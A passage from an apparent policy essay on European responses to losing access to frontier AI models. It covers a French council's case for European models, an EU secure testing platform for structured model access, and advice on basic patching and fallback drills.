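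The French AI and Digital Council does not accept that conclusion. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), its note on the June order, argues that France and Europe must build their own frontier models, with public computing power reserved for the purpose and a preference for European suppliers in public procurement. The council is right that a fallback someone else trains can also disappear, since Moonshot may decide not to publish its next model. It also corrects a common mistake by pointing out that data centres in France don't protect against a shutdown if the models inside them are American. But a European frontier model would take years and cost many billions, and it would not have helped ENISA in June. For the next few years, it can only supplement the other measures.

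The Commission and ENISA are already drafting a plan for structured access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform developed with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Techzine reported in September that the platform should be ready by the end of 2026. It would address the problem that held up the talks in June, when Anthropic had a model to offer but the EU had no approved place to host it. If the platform can host models from several developers, and the AI Office can use it as well as ENISA, the next negotiation could begin with the terms of testing instead of the security of the facility.

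None of these measures helps much if an organisation doesn't install its updates. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with limited money will almost certainly gain more today from better basic security than from training a model. Past attacks support this view, since even the AI-run campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend regular drills in which critical operators switch from a commercial model to the domestic fallback. A first drill could repeat 12 June, with the main model cut off on a Friday evening and a half-finished scan of a hospital network to complete by Monday.
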